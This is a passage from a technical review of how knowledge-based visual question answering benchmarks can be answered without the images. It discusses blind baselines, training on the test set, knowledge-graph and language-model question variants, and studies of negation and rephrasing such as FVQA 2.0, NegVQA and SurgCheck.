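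The following year, Lin and Byrne (2022), in *Retrieval Augmented Visual Question Answering with Outside Knowledge*, trained T5, a text-only language model, on the OK-VQA questions and answers without the images. It scored 28.05 out of 100 on the test set. An answer gets full marks if at least three annotators gave it, and part marks if fewer did. Adding text descriptions of the image raised the score to 46.16, and adding retrieved documents raised it to 53.81. The question alone therefore earned about half of the full system's score.

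Lin and Byrne examined the blind model's correct answers and attributed most of them to random guessing. But the model was following a question prior. It answered "hawk" when asked what type of bird was in the picture and "winter" when asked the season, whatever the picture showed. These answers are sometimes right because some test pictures do show hawks, and because many answers recur. By Lin and Byrne's count, which differs from that of Jain and colleagues, about 75% of the answers to training questions appear again in the test set.

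Chen and colleagues (2023) had people judge whether questions in an OK-VQA sample needed the image. The annotators judged that 20% could be answered without it and another 50.8% by looking at it, which together make up the 70.8% that needed no search engine. Only one person judged each question, so the split is approximate. The 20% is also not directly comparable with the blind model's score of 28.05, which can include correct guesses on questions that need the image. A person would need the picture to answer the bird question, but a model that always answers "hawk" will sometimes get it right.

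InfoSeek questions are much harder to answer without the image. Chen and colleagues gave PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, five worked examples and then the questions alone. It scored 23.8% on OK-VQA, but only 5.6% on the InfoSeek questions written by people and 4.3% on those made from templates. On ViQuAE it scored 31.5%, ahead of the best system that used the images (22.1%). Some ViQuAE questions, such as "Who betrayed him for 30 pieces of silver?", can be answered without the picture, which in this case shows Jesus.

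The contrast comes from how much each question narrows down the answer. "Who designed this building?" fits thousands of buildings with different architects, so a model can't pick the right architect without identifying the building in the photograph. Chen and colleagues also made common answers less frequent when they built the template questions. Many OK-VQA questions are about kinds of things and have few plausible answers.

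But InfoSeek is also hard with the image. The best model that relied on its weights scored 10.8% on the questions written by people, so PaLM got about half as many right without the image. On OK-VQA, PaLM got about a third as many right as the best model with images (66.1%). These comparisons are rough because they involve different models, but they show that a blind score near zero can partly reflect a difficult test. PaLM without the image even beat some models that had it. On one set of template questions with numerical answers, it scored 11.4%, compared with 5.8% for the VLM BLIP2. An answer within 10% of the correct number counts as right, so a sensible guess at the length of a bird can succeed.

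### Training on the test set

A blind test shows what a model can already guess, but not what it could guess after learning the habits of a particular benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, proposed that designers measure this before they release a benchmark. The method has five steps:

1. Split the test set at random into five parts.
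2. Train a text-only language model on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the parts.
3. Give it the questions in the fifth part and record the probability it assigns to each correct option. This is the question's bias score, $s(x)$. For questions with numerical answers, the score is how close the model's answer comes.
4. Repeat until each part has been held out once, then average the scores over the whole benchmark.
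5. Subtract the scores that the same model got before the training.

The last step separates what the model already knew from what it learned from the benchmark. Suppose the spoon question has four options, and the trained model gives "spoon" a probability of 0.8. If it gave "spoon" 0.7 before training, it mostly relied on what it already knew about spoons. If it gave "spoon" only 0.25 before training, it learned the answer from patterns in the other questions.

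Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B as the blind model:

| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which test spatial understanding, build their questions from templates, and the answers follow patterns that a model can learn. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". When a CV-Bench question asks whether some books or another object is closer to the camera, the books are closer in 60 of 64 cases. Brown and colleagues call these patterns statistical shortcuts. An ordinary blind test can miss them because it removes the image without training the model first. On multiple-choice questions, the untrained model scored about the same on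 VSI-Bench (25.5) as on MMStar (24.2), which its makers filtered to require vision. Training raised its score by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and by 5.4 on MMStar.

A knowledge-based shortcut uses what a language model learned in pretraining, such as the usual height of a refrigerator. MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with images, seems to have many. Training on its questions hardly helped Qwen2-7B, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice ones without the images. Brown and colleagues also compared three sizes of the VLM LLaVA-OneVision. Without the images, scores rose with the size of its language model on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. On MMMU, using a larger language model raised scores more than adding the images did.

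The separation isn't perfect. Training on MMMU added 5.4 points, about as much as on MMStar, when the gain was measured by correct answers instead of probability. A larger model may also have memorised more of the public test questions, which would raise its blind score without any general knowledge. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset in the prompt made models noticeably more accurate, which suggests some memorisation.

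Recalling facts is part of KB-VQA, so it matters whether a high blind score comes from stored knowledge or from a lopsided set of answers. In the first case, the questions reveal too much about their subjects, and the designer should reword them. In the second, the designer needs more varied answers. If a dataset includes question variants, each variant should be in the same split as its original. Otherwise the blind model trains on near-copies of its test questions.

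Designers can also delete the questions with the highest bias scores. On VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters based on the answer patterns to remove 54% of the questions. The blind score of a video model trained on similar questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the difference between the two grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4.

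### Frontier models and medical images

More recent models can do well on many benchmarks without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six general and medical benchmarks, none of them among the KB-VQA datasets above. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. That figure includes answers that random guessing would get right. A model that scores 50% with images on a four-option test would keep half its accuracy by choosing at random, since it would still score about 25%, so the blind gap is a fairer measure.

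They trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat all the frontier models they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. As with VSI-Bench, the model had learned patterns in the benchmark's text.

Zafar and colleagues asked whether training that improves accuracy also makes a model depend more on the image. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks: one without medical training, one trained on text-only medical questions, and one trained on medical questions with images. The training rewarded only correct answers. The version trained with images was the most accurate, at 58.8%, compared with 56.5% for the version without medical training. But it had the lowest image sensitivity, the share of answers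 that change when a random image from the same benchmark replaces the right one. Its score was 39.8%, compared with 48.2% for the version without medical training and 50.0% for the one trained on text.

Zafar and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model did not use the image for the other 60.2% of its answers. If the question is whether the liver is normal and both scans show a normal liver, a model that reads both scans correctly will give the same answer twice. Replacing the images with grey rectangles also lowered the image-trained version's accuracy by 12.5 points, almost the same as the untrained version's 13.0. The two measures gave opposite results on one benchmark, VQA-RAD, where the image-trained version lost more accuracy than the untrained one when the image was grey (19 points against 10) but changed fewer of its answers when the image was wrong (29% against 43%). The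 image-trained version's overall lead in accuracy over the untrained version is about nine questions.

*When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, the three researchers' summary for Cohere Labs, describes a case in which the models got a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal scan. The text-trained version noted that a chest X-ray was unsuitable for judging the liver but still called the liver normal. The image-trained version declined to answer. The summary also reports that the text-trained version scored higher on PathVQA with the wrong images (65%) than with the right ones (56%). With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for that difference includes zero, so it could easily be chance.

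### What a model does when it has the image

High blind accuracy shows that items can be answered without the image, but not that a model ignores the image when it has one. A model that answers "spoon" with no photograph may still use the photograph when given one, and only a further test, such as replacing the spoon with a ladle, can show whether it does. On VRU-Accident, the blind gap and the visual gain were both large, so the models could guess many answers without the video but still benefited from it.

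Deleting every question that a model answers correctly without the image is wasteful, because some of those answers may be lucky guesses. If two models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right on about 44% of questions, however well made the questions are. Asadi and colleagues proposed a filter of this kind, and when Korkut and colleagues applied it with two models, it cut VRU-Accident from 6,000 questions to 2,709.

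Korkut and colleagues' own definition and accuracies give a visual gain of about +30.6 points on the remaining questions, but they report −10.65 and take this as evidence that the filter removes questions where the video helps. The −10.65 is the fall in accuracy with video, from 63.03% to 52.38%. Their alternative method removes questions with high scores, where a question's score is how confidently text-only models get it right minus how much the video raises the probability of the correct answer. It kept 4,088 questions with a visual gain of 25.49 points, so its advantage is that it keeps more of the benchmark.

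Low accuracy without the image doesn't rule out shortcuts, because some shortcuts depend on the image. For example, a model might answer "spoon" whenever the question mentions food and the image shows a bowl.

Lan and colleagues found similar behaviour on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture. They took pictures that did contain the object, such as a baseball glove, and blacked out its pixels. The seven models still said it was there in 67–94% of cases, compared with 93–99% before. The black shape may have revealed what the object was, so the researchers also used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one. Six models then said "yes" in 27–63% of cases, although the right answer was always "no". The rest of the scene probably suggested the missing object, as a baseball player suggests a glove. These models had scored near chance on POPE with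 no image, so a blind test alone would not have revealed the problem.

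## Variants generated from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph can supply facts that a scene graph lacks, such as that ladles scoop food. It stores each fact as a triple $(h, r, t)$ of a head, a relation and a tail. In (spoon, UsedFor, scooping food), "spoon" is the head and "scooping food" is the tail. The same head or tail often appears in many triples. A program that starts from the triple behind an existing question can therefore keep "spoon" and look for other uses for spoons, or keep "scooping food" and look for other objects used for it.

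Lin and colleagues used this method to build FVQA 2.0, an enlarged test set for FVQA. The original dataset uses only 4,216 of about 220,000 available triples, and about 70% of its answers appear fewer than three times. When a question depended on a triple missing from the training data, systems often answered "person", the most frequent answer in the dataset. The original test set has the same uneven distribution of answers, so a system that does this can still score well on it.

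### From "storing liquid" to "holding water"

In the paper's worked example, the question is "what is used for storing liquid in this image?", the answer is "bottle", and the triple is (bottle, UsedFor, store liquid). A rule-based program finds the tail of the triple in the question and replaces it with a blank, leaving the template "what is used for ___ in this image?" It then looks for other triples with the same head and relation, such as ConceptNet's (bottle, UsedFor, hold water), and fills the blank to produce "what is used for holding water in this image?" The answer is still "bottle", so no one has to write or label the new question by hand.

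Lin and colleagues made no templates from the questions (under 10%) whose answers depend on a particular scene, such as what people often find in the place shown. Two annotators then spent about an hour removing templates that wouldn't work with another photograph, such as those about the object in the lower right. Removing near-duplicates left 440 templates.

The program next finds a photograph with a bottle in it. Visual Genome, a dataset of photographs with labelled objects, includes 619 of FVQA's photographs. For each new question, the program lists the photographs whose labels include the answer and picks the one it has used least. Without this rule, a few photographs with many labelled objects could end up in most of the variants. The program generated 3,805 items in all.

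Two volunteers from the research group then checked the items independently, and an item was kept only if both accepted it. They removed 432 counter-intuitive triples but left minor grammatical mistakes, such as "is used for carry people". When several objects in a photograph fitted the question, they listed every correct answer, as was the case for about 11% of the final items. The final set has 2,820 items, 74% of those generated, and includes 1,671 new triples. Without this check, about a quarter of the items would have been faulty, and errors on them could have been mistaken for evidence of shortcuts.

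FVQA comes with five divisions of its images into a training half and a test half. Lin and colleagues tested each system only on variants of test questions, because a system may already have learned the phrasing of a template taken from a training question. On average, each division has 435 originating questions (the FVQA questions behind the variants) and 1,376 variants, or about three for each original.

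### Same question or same answer

In a FixQ variant, the question stays the same but the photograph and the right answer change. The program replaces the head of the triple and keeps the rest, so $(h, r, t)$ becomes $(h', r, t)$. For example, one original question is which object in the image is hollow, and the answer is a tennis ball. The variant pairs the same question with a photograph of a bowl. A model will get the variant wrong if it has a question prior that links "hollow" to "tennis ball", or if it takes a knowledge-recall shortcut and names the first hollow thing it recalls.

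In a FixA variant, the answer stays the same but the question changes. The head stays in place and the rest of the triple can change, giving $(h, r', t')$. For example, "Which object in this image can hold liquid?" becomes "Which object in this image can break easily?", and the answer to both is "glass". These variants can catch a model that has tied an answer to particular words. However, the new question depends on a different fact, so a model that fails may not know that glass breaks easily. FixA variants also can't show whether the model used the image, since a model without it could answer "glass" both times.

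Both types are less controlled than replacing the spoon with a ladle on the same table, because the program assigns a photograph to every variant, and the background, lighting and size of the object can all change at once. FVQA's volunteers chose something they had noticed in the image, while the program accepts any labelled object, even one that is small or half hidden. A new photograph may also lack the bowl, and the variant can then fail to detect the shortcut that combines "food" with a visible bowl.

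The data in FVQA 2.0 could be used to test for visual shortcuts, though the paper doesn't do this directly. The dataset has 2,820 variants on at most 619 photographs, or four or five questions per photograph on average. Grouping the results by photograph would show whether a model always names the most prominent object, but Lin and colleagues did not report scores this way.

### How much accuracy fell

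Lin and colleagues trained four systems on the original FVQA questions. RAVQA-NoDPR and RAVQA-DPR are versions of the system that Lin and Byrne built for OK-VQA. Both turn the image into text, such as object names and a caption, and pass it to T5. RAVQA-DPR also retrieves five triples written as text, such as "[car] has [4 wheels]". TRiG is similar to RAVQA-DPR but combines the retrieved text differently. ZS-F-VQA is a much smaller system that merges separate predictions about the answer, the fact and the relation.

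| System | Originating questions | Variants | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZS-F-VQA | 63.67% | 49.97% | 13.70 |
| TRiG | 81.67% | 68.86% | 12.81 |
| RAVQA-NoDPR | 84.59% | 71.48% | 13.11 |
| RAVQA-DPR | 87.52% | 76.91% | 10.61 |

These are averages over the five divisions, with standard deviations of at most 3.3 points, so the drops are too large to be noise from the choice of division. RAVQA-DPR lost the least, perhaps because it can look up triples that weren't in its training data. The paper doesn't report pair accuracy, so the table doesn't show how often a system answered an original correctly but failed on its variants.

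The originating questions are also unusually easy. All four systems scored lower on FVQA's standard test set than on the variants, with RAVQA-DPR scoring 69.56% on the standard set. The drop therefore reflects how easy the originals are as much as how hard the variants are.

Part of the reason is that systems can often guess the answers to the original questions. Without images, RAVQA-DPR still answered 57.53% of the originals correctly, compared with 50.02% of the variants and 43.83% of the standard test. From the originals to the variants, its accuracy fell by 7.5 points without images and 10.6 points with them, while the gain from adding images fell only from 30.0 points to 26.9. About 70% of the drop therefore appears even without the image, which suggests that accuracy fell mainly because the variants are harder to guess. This breakdown is rough because a system may guess differently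 when it has an image, but it fits a system that uses the image a good deal and also benefits from familiar answers.

### Which type of variant was harder

The two RAVQA systems scored about 88% on FixA variants and about 69% on FixQ variants. Lin and colleagues suggest that familiar wording led the systems towards frequent answers when only the photograph and the answer changed, while T5 handled different questions about the same object well. The program also assigned photographs to the FixA variants, and the systems did about as well on them as on the originals. If the labels are right, changing the photograph alone does not seem to reduce accuracy much.

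But the paper gives the sizes of the two groups both ways round. Its text counts 1,129 FixQ and 246 FixA variants per division, while its table of dataset sizes lists 1,129 FixA and 246 FixQ. The reported accuracies can be used to check which is right. If there are 1,129 FixQ variants, overall accuracy should be about

$$\frac{1129 \times 69\% + 246 \times 88\%}{1375} \approx 72.4\%.$$

With the counts reversed, it should be about

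$$\frac{246 \times 69\% + 1129 \times 88\%}{1375} \approx 84.6\%.$$

The two systems actually scored 71.48% and 76.91%, so the counts in the text fit and those in the table don't.

This calculation shows only that the larger group had the lower accuracy. It would give the same result if the table were right but the paper had swapped the two groups' names when reporting their accuracies. RAVQA-DPR's score without images gives some reason to consider this. It got 50.02% of the variants right, or about 688 of 1,376. Even if that included all 246 FixA variants, it must also have got about 442 (39%) of the 1,129 FixQ variants right.

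The 39% score is surprisingly high. A deterministic system without the image can't get both an original and its FixQ variant right, unless the variant accepts several answers, and RAVQA-DPR got 57.5% of the originals right. If the variants are spread evenly over the originals, it could get at most about 42% of the FixQ variants right. To reach 39%, it would have to get every FixA variant right, along with nearly every FixQ variant whose original it got wrong. An uneven spread or swapped labels could explain the result. Lin and colleagues released the dataset, so a recount could settle this. Until then, the overall drop is better established than the finding that FixQ is the harder type.

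### Training on generated variants

The same program can also produce training data. For each division, Lin and colleagues generated an average of 2,262 variants from training questions and used them at random in place of the originals during training. To avoid the cost of annotation, they accepted some faulty items. The table shows accuracy before and after the training questions included variants:

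| System | Standard test | Originating questions | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZS-F-VQA | 48.16% → 48.57% | 63.67% → 64.63% | 49.97% → 74.06% |
| TRiG | 64.94% → 65.73% | 81.67% → 83.48% | 68.86% → 79.79% |
| RAVQA-NoDPR | 66.19% → 66.70% | 84.59% → 85.75% | 71.48% → 82.38% |
| RAVQA-DPR | 69.56% → 69.90% | 87.52% → 88.33% | 76.91% → 85.05% |

Accuracy on the variants rose by 8 to 24 points, while accuracy on the standard test hardly changed. For the three systems based on language models, the accuracy gap between originals and variants shrank to between 3 and 4 points.

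The systems may have learned to rely less on the wording of the question. Training now included the same question with different answers, so the wording predicted the answer less reliably. But the new training data also contained more of the rare answers and unfamiliar triples used in the variants. A system could improve by learning these without relying on the image any more than before.

The paper's analysis of answer frequency favours this second explanation. Lin and colleagues grouped RAVQA-DPR's results on the variants by how often each answer appears in the original FVQA. Before the new training, the system did much worse on rare answers. After it was trained on data with more examples of those answers, most of the gap disappeared.

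The other results are less informative. Accuracy rose by about 10 points on both the FixQ and FixA variants, which could come from better coverage or from weaker ties to particular phrases. Accuracy on the standard test stayed flat, which also fits both explanations. The test's answers follow the original distribution, so coverage of rare answers adds little, and relying on familiar associations still often works.

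The two explanations also overlap, because a system that has rarely seen an answer is more likely to fall back on a frequent one. To separate them, a researcher could test the retrained systems on variants whose answers and triples never appeared in the training variants. If accuracy still rose, coverage of those facts couldn't explain the gain. Running the retrained systems without images would also help, and the paper reports blind scores only for systems trained on the original questions.

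ZS-F-VQA's result also calls for caution, because after the new training it scored 74.06% on the variants but only 64.63% on the originals. A system that had only become better at handling changes should not score nearly 10 points higher on the changed questions. It may have learned what generated questions look like, or which objects tend to be the answers in this small pool of photographs. Lin and colleagues used different templates for training and testing, but they don't say whether the same photograph could appear in both sets of variants.

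### Word swaps in S3VQA and ordinary VQA

FVQA 2.0 needed little manual work because the triple supplies both the new question and its answer. Jain and colleagues had earlier built S3VQA using a hierarchy of object names, so that its questions would require the image. Open Images, a collection of labelled photographs, lists "peacock" under the broader label "bird". For a label such as "peacock", they found a suitable Wikipedia page and had a T5 model generate questions and answers from its text. They kept the questions that named the peacock and replaced the name with "this bird". Annotators then corrected the grammar, chose among paraphrases and removed questions that needed only the image or weren't about facts. Each remaining question was paired with a photograph of a peacock.

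To answer such a question, a system has to reverse the replacement by selecting the words "this bird", substituting "peacock" and searching for the answer. Jain and colleagues built a system that works in these steps and scored each one. After training on S3VQA, it selected the right words for 94.9% of the test questions and the right object for 61.9%, but found the right answer for only 23.3%. Most of its failures therefore came after it had selected the right words. A single accuracy score, like those for FVQA 2.0, doesn't show which step failed.

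Guessing frequent answers also works less well on S3VQA, because only 11.6% of its test answers occur in the training set, compared with almost half for OK-VQA. BLOCK, a VQA model that chooses among training answers, scored close to zero. But S3VQA doesn't pair originals with variants, so it can't be used to test whether a model changes its answer when an owl replaces the peacock.

Jain and colleagues also marked the words to replace in 2,640 OK-VQA questions. Replacing those words with the correct object's name raised the score of their step-by-step system from 18.07 to 33.55, but raised BLOCK's only from 24.12 to 25.74. BLOCK may already have recognised many of the objects, or it may have been unable to use the names because it didn't search for facts.

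A knowledge graph can also supply words to swap without supplying a new answer, which makes the results much harder to interpret. In 2023, Stoikou, Lymperaiou and Stamou, in *Knowledge-Based Counterfactual Queries for Visual Question Answering*, tested ViLT, an earlier VLM, on ordinary VQA questions. They replaced words using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and a hierarchy of colours. "Dog" could become the broader "canine", the narrower "labrador" or the related "wolf". On VQA v2, the scores for some of these changes were:

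| Change to the question | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Verb replaced with a synonym | 76.8% | 64.1% |
| Noun replaced with a broader word | 75.2% | 60.8% |
| Noun replaced with a related word | 76.9% | 54.0% |
| Colour replaced with a very different one | 69.6% | 45.8% |

Stoikou and colleagues take the lower scores as a possible sign of bias, but they had no new answer key for the changed questions. Changing "dog" to "wolf" in a question may well change the right answer. A model that correctly changes its answer can then be marked wrong, so a large drop may partly reflect correct responses to the new wording. The smallest drop in this table came from synonyms, which should leave the answer unchanged, but synonyms from WordNet often don't fit the context. Substituting them turned "hot dog" into "raging dog", and "Do you see any motorcycle helmets?" into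 a question about understanding the helmets.

Individual answers can reveal more than these averages. When a question about a horse's colour was changed to ask about a zebra, ViLT changed its answer from "brown" to "black and white", though the photograph showed a horse. Stoikou and colleagues suggest that the model had used knowledge from its pretraining instead of the image, which would be a knowledge-recall shortcut. Another question was changed to ask about a bird on a man's truck instead of his bike, and ViLT still answered "parrot". The picture had no truck, and the parrot was the only bird.

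### Graph-based tests on later models

None of the four systems in FVQA 2.0 resembles a current VLM. Both RAVQA systems work from a text description of the image, so they may miss an object because the description leaves it out. Larger models trained on far more images may have less trouble with rare answers, but they may also have memorized more of the associations that cause mistakes on FixQ variants.

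Newer work applies graph-based generation to larger models but does not pair originals with variants. In *ReasonVQA*, Tran, Tran and colleagues (2025) linked labelled objects in photographs to Wikidata and filled in hand-written templates. For a photograph of a skyscraper, "Who designed ___?" becomes "Who designed this skyscraper?" Nesting one template inside another produces questions that need two or three facts. The full dataset has 4.2 million questions, and people judged 96% of a sample of 1,000 correct.

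Tran and colleagues also made a balanced version of a smaller set by removing many of the questions with frequent answers. GPT-4o scored 62.8 on the unbalanced version and 60.8 on the balanced one, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 59.3 and 58.1. These small differences are weak evidence that the models rely little on frequent answers, because the balancing kept only the ten most common answers for each property and so removed the rare answers on which RAVQA-DPR had done worst. The scores also average how similar each answer is in meaning to the expected one, so a wrong answer can get partial credit. Further training on ReasonVQA raised the score of a small PaliGemma 2 model from 40.1 to 66.8. As with FVQA 2.0, this gain could come from new knowledge or from familiarity with the templates.

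Several 2026 benchmarks address particular weaknesses in this way of generating questions. *VISPATH* (2026) has 2,000 questions built from chains of two to four Wikidata facts. Only the image identifies the starting entity, and the benchmark excludes chains with more than one possible answer. *MKG-RAG-Bench* (2026) uses GPT-5 to turn triples into questions and a program to crop, rotate, recolour or replace the question images, so that a retrieval system can't rely on matching an identical picture. *WikiVQABench* (2026) uses a language model to write multiple-choice questions from an image caption and a set of triples, while *KBE-DME* (2025) adds triples to existing questions. These methods can remove some shortcuts from a benchmark, but without matched originals they can't show how a model responds to a single change.

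*KG-ViP* (Li, Ke and colleagues, 2026) later tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all 2,820 FVQA 2.0 variants. The model scored 38.90 without outside knowledge and 60.40 with the paper's method, which combines a scene graph of the photograph with a knowledge graph. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 1 and could give partial credit. RAVQA-NoDPR scored higher, at 71.48%, but that doesn't mean Qwen is worse at the task, because RAVQA-NoDPR had learned from training on FVQA what kind of answer the dataset expects.

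The gain from outside knowledge is also hard to generalise because Li and colleagues searched a graph with only 1,767 links. FVQA's knowledge bases hold about 220,000 triples, so they contain far more wrong facts to retrieve. Li and colleagues also did not run the questions the variants came from or separate FixQ from FixA variants, so we can't tell from their scores whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses accuracy, as the older systems did, when a familiar question comes with a new photograph.

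## Variants written by a language model

A language model can rewrite almost any question, including the irregular ones that crowd workers wrote for OK-VQA. It isn't limited to the kinds of question a template's author planned for or the facts in a knowledge graph. For example, it can turn the question about scooping food into "What here would you serve soup with?" without a template or a matching triple. But it can also change a question's meaning by accident or supply a wrong answer, whereas in FVQA 2.0 the answer to the new question came from the triple.

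Whether a wrong answer is evidence of a shortcut depends on how the rewrite changed the question. A model that changes its answer when only the wording changes has a different problem from one that can't answer a harder question.

### Same meaning, different words

Rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the answer. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested this by having Qwen3-8B, a text-only language model, write ten rephrasings of each question and translate it into 11 languages. Each translation included a request to answer in English. The study covers general VQA, and the questions used to test wording came from NaturalBench and need little outside knowledge.

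They call a question stable if the model gives the same answer to the original and to every rewrite. Formally, the entropy of its answers, which Si and colleagues used in normalised form to measure how lopsided answers are, must be zero. For comparison, they also made 27 small changes to each image, such as shifting it by a few pixels. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered 78.7% of the original questions correctly, were:

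| Change | Stable questions | Accuracy on stable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 67% | 85% |
| Translation | 61% | 87% |
| Small changes to the image | 71% | 88% |
| All three | 43% | 91% |

A question counts as unstable if even one rephrasing changes the model's answer, so 33% of questions can be unstable even if the model changes its answer on far fewer than 33% of rephrasings. If each of ten rephrasings independently had a 4% chance of changing the answer, about 34% of questions would be unstable. Image changes produced a similar gap for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where 4% of the changed images led to a different answer but 23% of the questions were affected at least once.

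Rosenfeld and colleagues turned off random sampling, so the changes in the model's answers aren't random noise. Some may come from bad rephrasings, the most common cause of false alarms in the tests by Cho and colleagues. Others may occur because the question is hard for the model. The figures in the table imply that the model correctly answered about 66% of the questions that were unstable under rephrasing, compared with 85% of the stable ones. But stability under rephrasing was only weakly correlated with the model's confidence (0.28, compared with 0.76 for changes to the image), so uncertainty may not fully explain the changed answers.

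In one example, the model answered "yes" when asked whether there were two monarch butterflies in the image, but "no" when asked whether the image showed two monarch butterflies. At least one of these answers depended on the wording, as would happen if the model relied on a question prior tied to particular words.

Passing an invariance test doesn't show that a model used the image or answered correctly. For about 10% of the questions in the study, the answers were stable under rephrasing but incorrect.

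### Adding "not"

A language model can also reverse the meaning of a question. For *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) took 9,018 multiple-choice questions from 20 VQA datasets and had GPT-4o negate them where possible. For example, "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" GPT-4o judged that some questions, such as "Find the value of x", could not sensibly be negated, which left 7,379 negated questions.

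To make the answer key, the researchers kept the correct option and one wrong option chosen at random, then swapped which one counted as correct. They checked 100 of the new questions by hand and found 97 correctly negated. People answered 89% of a sample of 100 correctly, and most of their mistakes were on questions that needed specialist knowledge.

All 20 VLMs did worse on the negated questions, by 29.7 points on average. Random guessing would score 50%, and at least nine of the models scored below that. Here are five of the results:

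| Model | Original questions | Negated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2% | 72.7% |
| Molmo-72B | 87.5% | 74.5% |
| Cambrian-34B | 87.4% | 59.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.3% | 40.3% |
| Molmo-1B | 80.7% | 32.2% |

Zhang and colleagues describe Qwen2-VL-72B as the best model, but Molmo-72B did slightly better on the negated questions.

A score below 50% suggests that a model often answers as if the word "not" were missing. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how often. Suppose a model ignores "not" in a share $s$ of the questions and otherwise does as well as before. Its accuracy on the negated questions should then be

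$$A' = (1-s)A + s(1-A),$$

where $A$ is its accuracy on the originals. This gives $s$ of about 23% for Qwen2-VL-72B, 17% for Molmo-72B and 79% for Molmo-1B. Jimenez and colleagues had found the same habit in LXMERT.

Zhang and colleagues also see a hint of a U-shaped pattern, in which accuracy on negated questions falls as models get larger and then recovers. They attribute the fall to models ignoring "not", since a model that does so is wrong more often as it gets better at the original questions. In the formula, $A'$ does fall as $A$ rises if $s$ is above one half. But the evidence for this pattern is thin. Accuracy in the Cambrian family fell from 55.7% to 50.3% and then rose to 59.9%, yet the middle model was no better than the smallest on the original questions. Accuracy in the Qwen2-VL family rose at every size. Two versions of Molmo with 7 billion parameters scored 38.6% and 55.3%,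 so factors other than size clearly matter a great deal.

These failures are mostly evidence of trouble with language rather than of shortcuts around the image. Suppose a photograph shows a spoon and a fork, and the question asks which one can't be used for scooping soup. A model can recognise both objects, recall what each is for and still answer "spoon" because it ignored the negation. NegVQA also consists mostly of general VQA questions. OK-VQA and A-OKVQA are two of its 20 sources, but Zhang and colleagues show the separate results for these two datasets only as curves, without exact figures.

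### Removing a revealing name

*SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions reworded to remove a word that gives the answer away. It uses 1,933 frames from videos of gallbladder surgery. An original question might ask what action "the bipolar" is performing, meaning bipolar forceps, which seal tissue with an electric current. A model can guess the action from what the forceps are usually for, without using the image. The variant refers only to "the tool", and the right answer stays the same.

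A program, not a language model, generated both versions from scene graphs. GPT-5-mini only judged free-text answers. The benchmark covers surgical VQA, not KB-VQA, but language models can also remove a name when rewriting, and the results show what to check in variants they write.

Without the instrument's name, a question may not make clear which instrument it refers to, so Shin and colleagues added a red box, an arrow, a position (such as the bottom right of the image), or a description (such as the tool in the operator's right hand).

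Five models trained on the original questions all lost accuracy when the names were removed, by 3.7 to 8.0 points. Without this training, the accuracy of four of these models changed less, from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 1.2. This suggests that much of the dependence on names came from training on questions that contained them.

The most informative result comes from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, which the researchers also tested without images. Its scores after training were:

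| Question about | Name and image | Name, no image | Image, no name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | 79.4 | 72.6 | 29.7 |
| The tissue acted on | 52.6 | 47.8 | 36.9 |

On action questions, the model's score fell only from 79.4 to 72.6 without the image of the operation. Removing the name but keeping the image lowered its score by almost 50 points.

The model had learned from questions that named the instrument, so "the tool" was unfamiliar wording. It also had to recognise the instrument itself, which made the question harder. Either could explain part of the fall in the third column. Neither affects the second column, where the question was worded as in training and only the image was missing. For this model, the instrument's name was enough to answer most of the action questions.

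The shortcut of answering from the name without the image was less effective when the answer depended on several things in the picture. For questions that ask for an anatomical structure located relative to another, the model scored 20.3 with an image and no name but 11.1 with a name and no image. For questions about the full combination of instrument, action and tissue, the scores were 16.5 and 6.4.

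### Adding facts to the chain

OK-VQA and A-OKVQA are public, so a model may have seen their questions in training. *KBE-DME*, which applies to KB-VQA itself, turns these questions into new ones that need more knowledge.

GPT-4o first converts an item into visual triples, which describe what the image shows, and textual triples, which state background facts. It then selects the key triples, the ones needed to answer the question. The researchers discard items with no visual key triples, because answering them shouldn't require the image.

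Some answers, such as "blue" for the colour of a bowl, are hard to build on because there is little to add to them. When an answer isn't a noun, the program reselects the triples. It looks for chains that start at the image and end in a noun, then bases a new question on the longest one.

The program can then extend the question. GPT-4o lists facts about the current answer, and filters remove facts that aren't representative, that don't end in a noun, or that lead back to something already in the chain. The program picks one of the remaining facts at random, makes its object the new answer, and has GPT-4o write a question that doesn't reveal the old answer. Each added fact is called a hop, and the program can add up to three.

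One OK-VQA item shows a group of red and black birds. It develops as follows:

| Stage | Question | Answer | New triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | What kind of birds are they? | Woodpecker | |
| One hop | What taxonomic order do they belong to? | Piciformes | (woodpecker, taxonomic order, Piciformes) |
| Two hops | What is their typical habitat? | Forests | (Piciformes, typical habitat, forests) |
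| Three hops | What is the main vegetation in that habitat? | Trees | A triple linking forests to trees |

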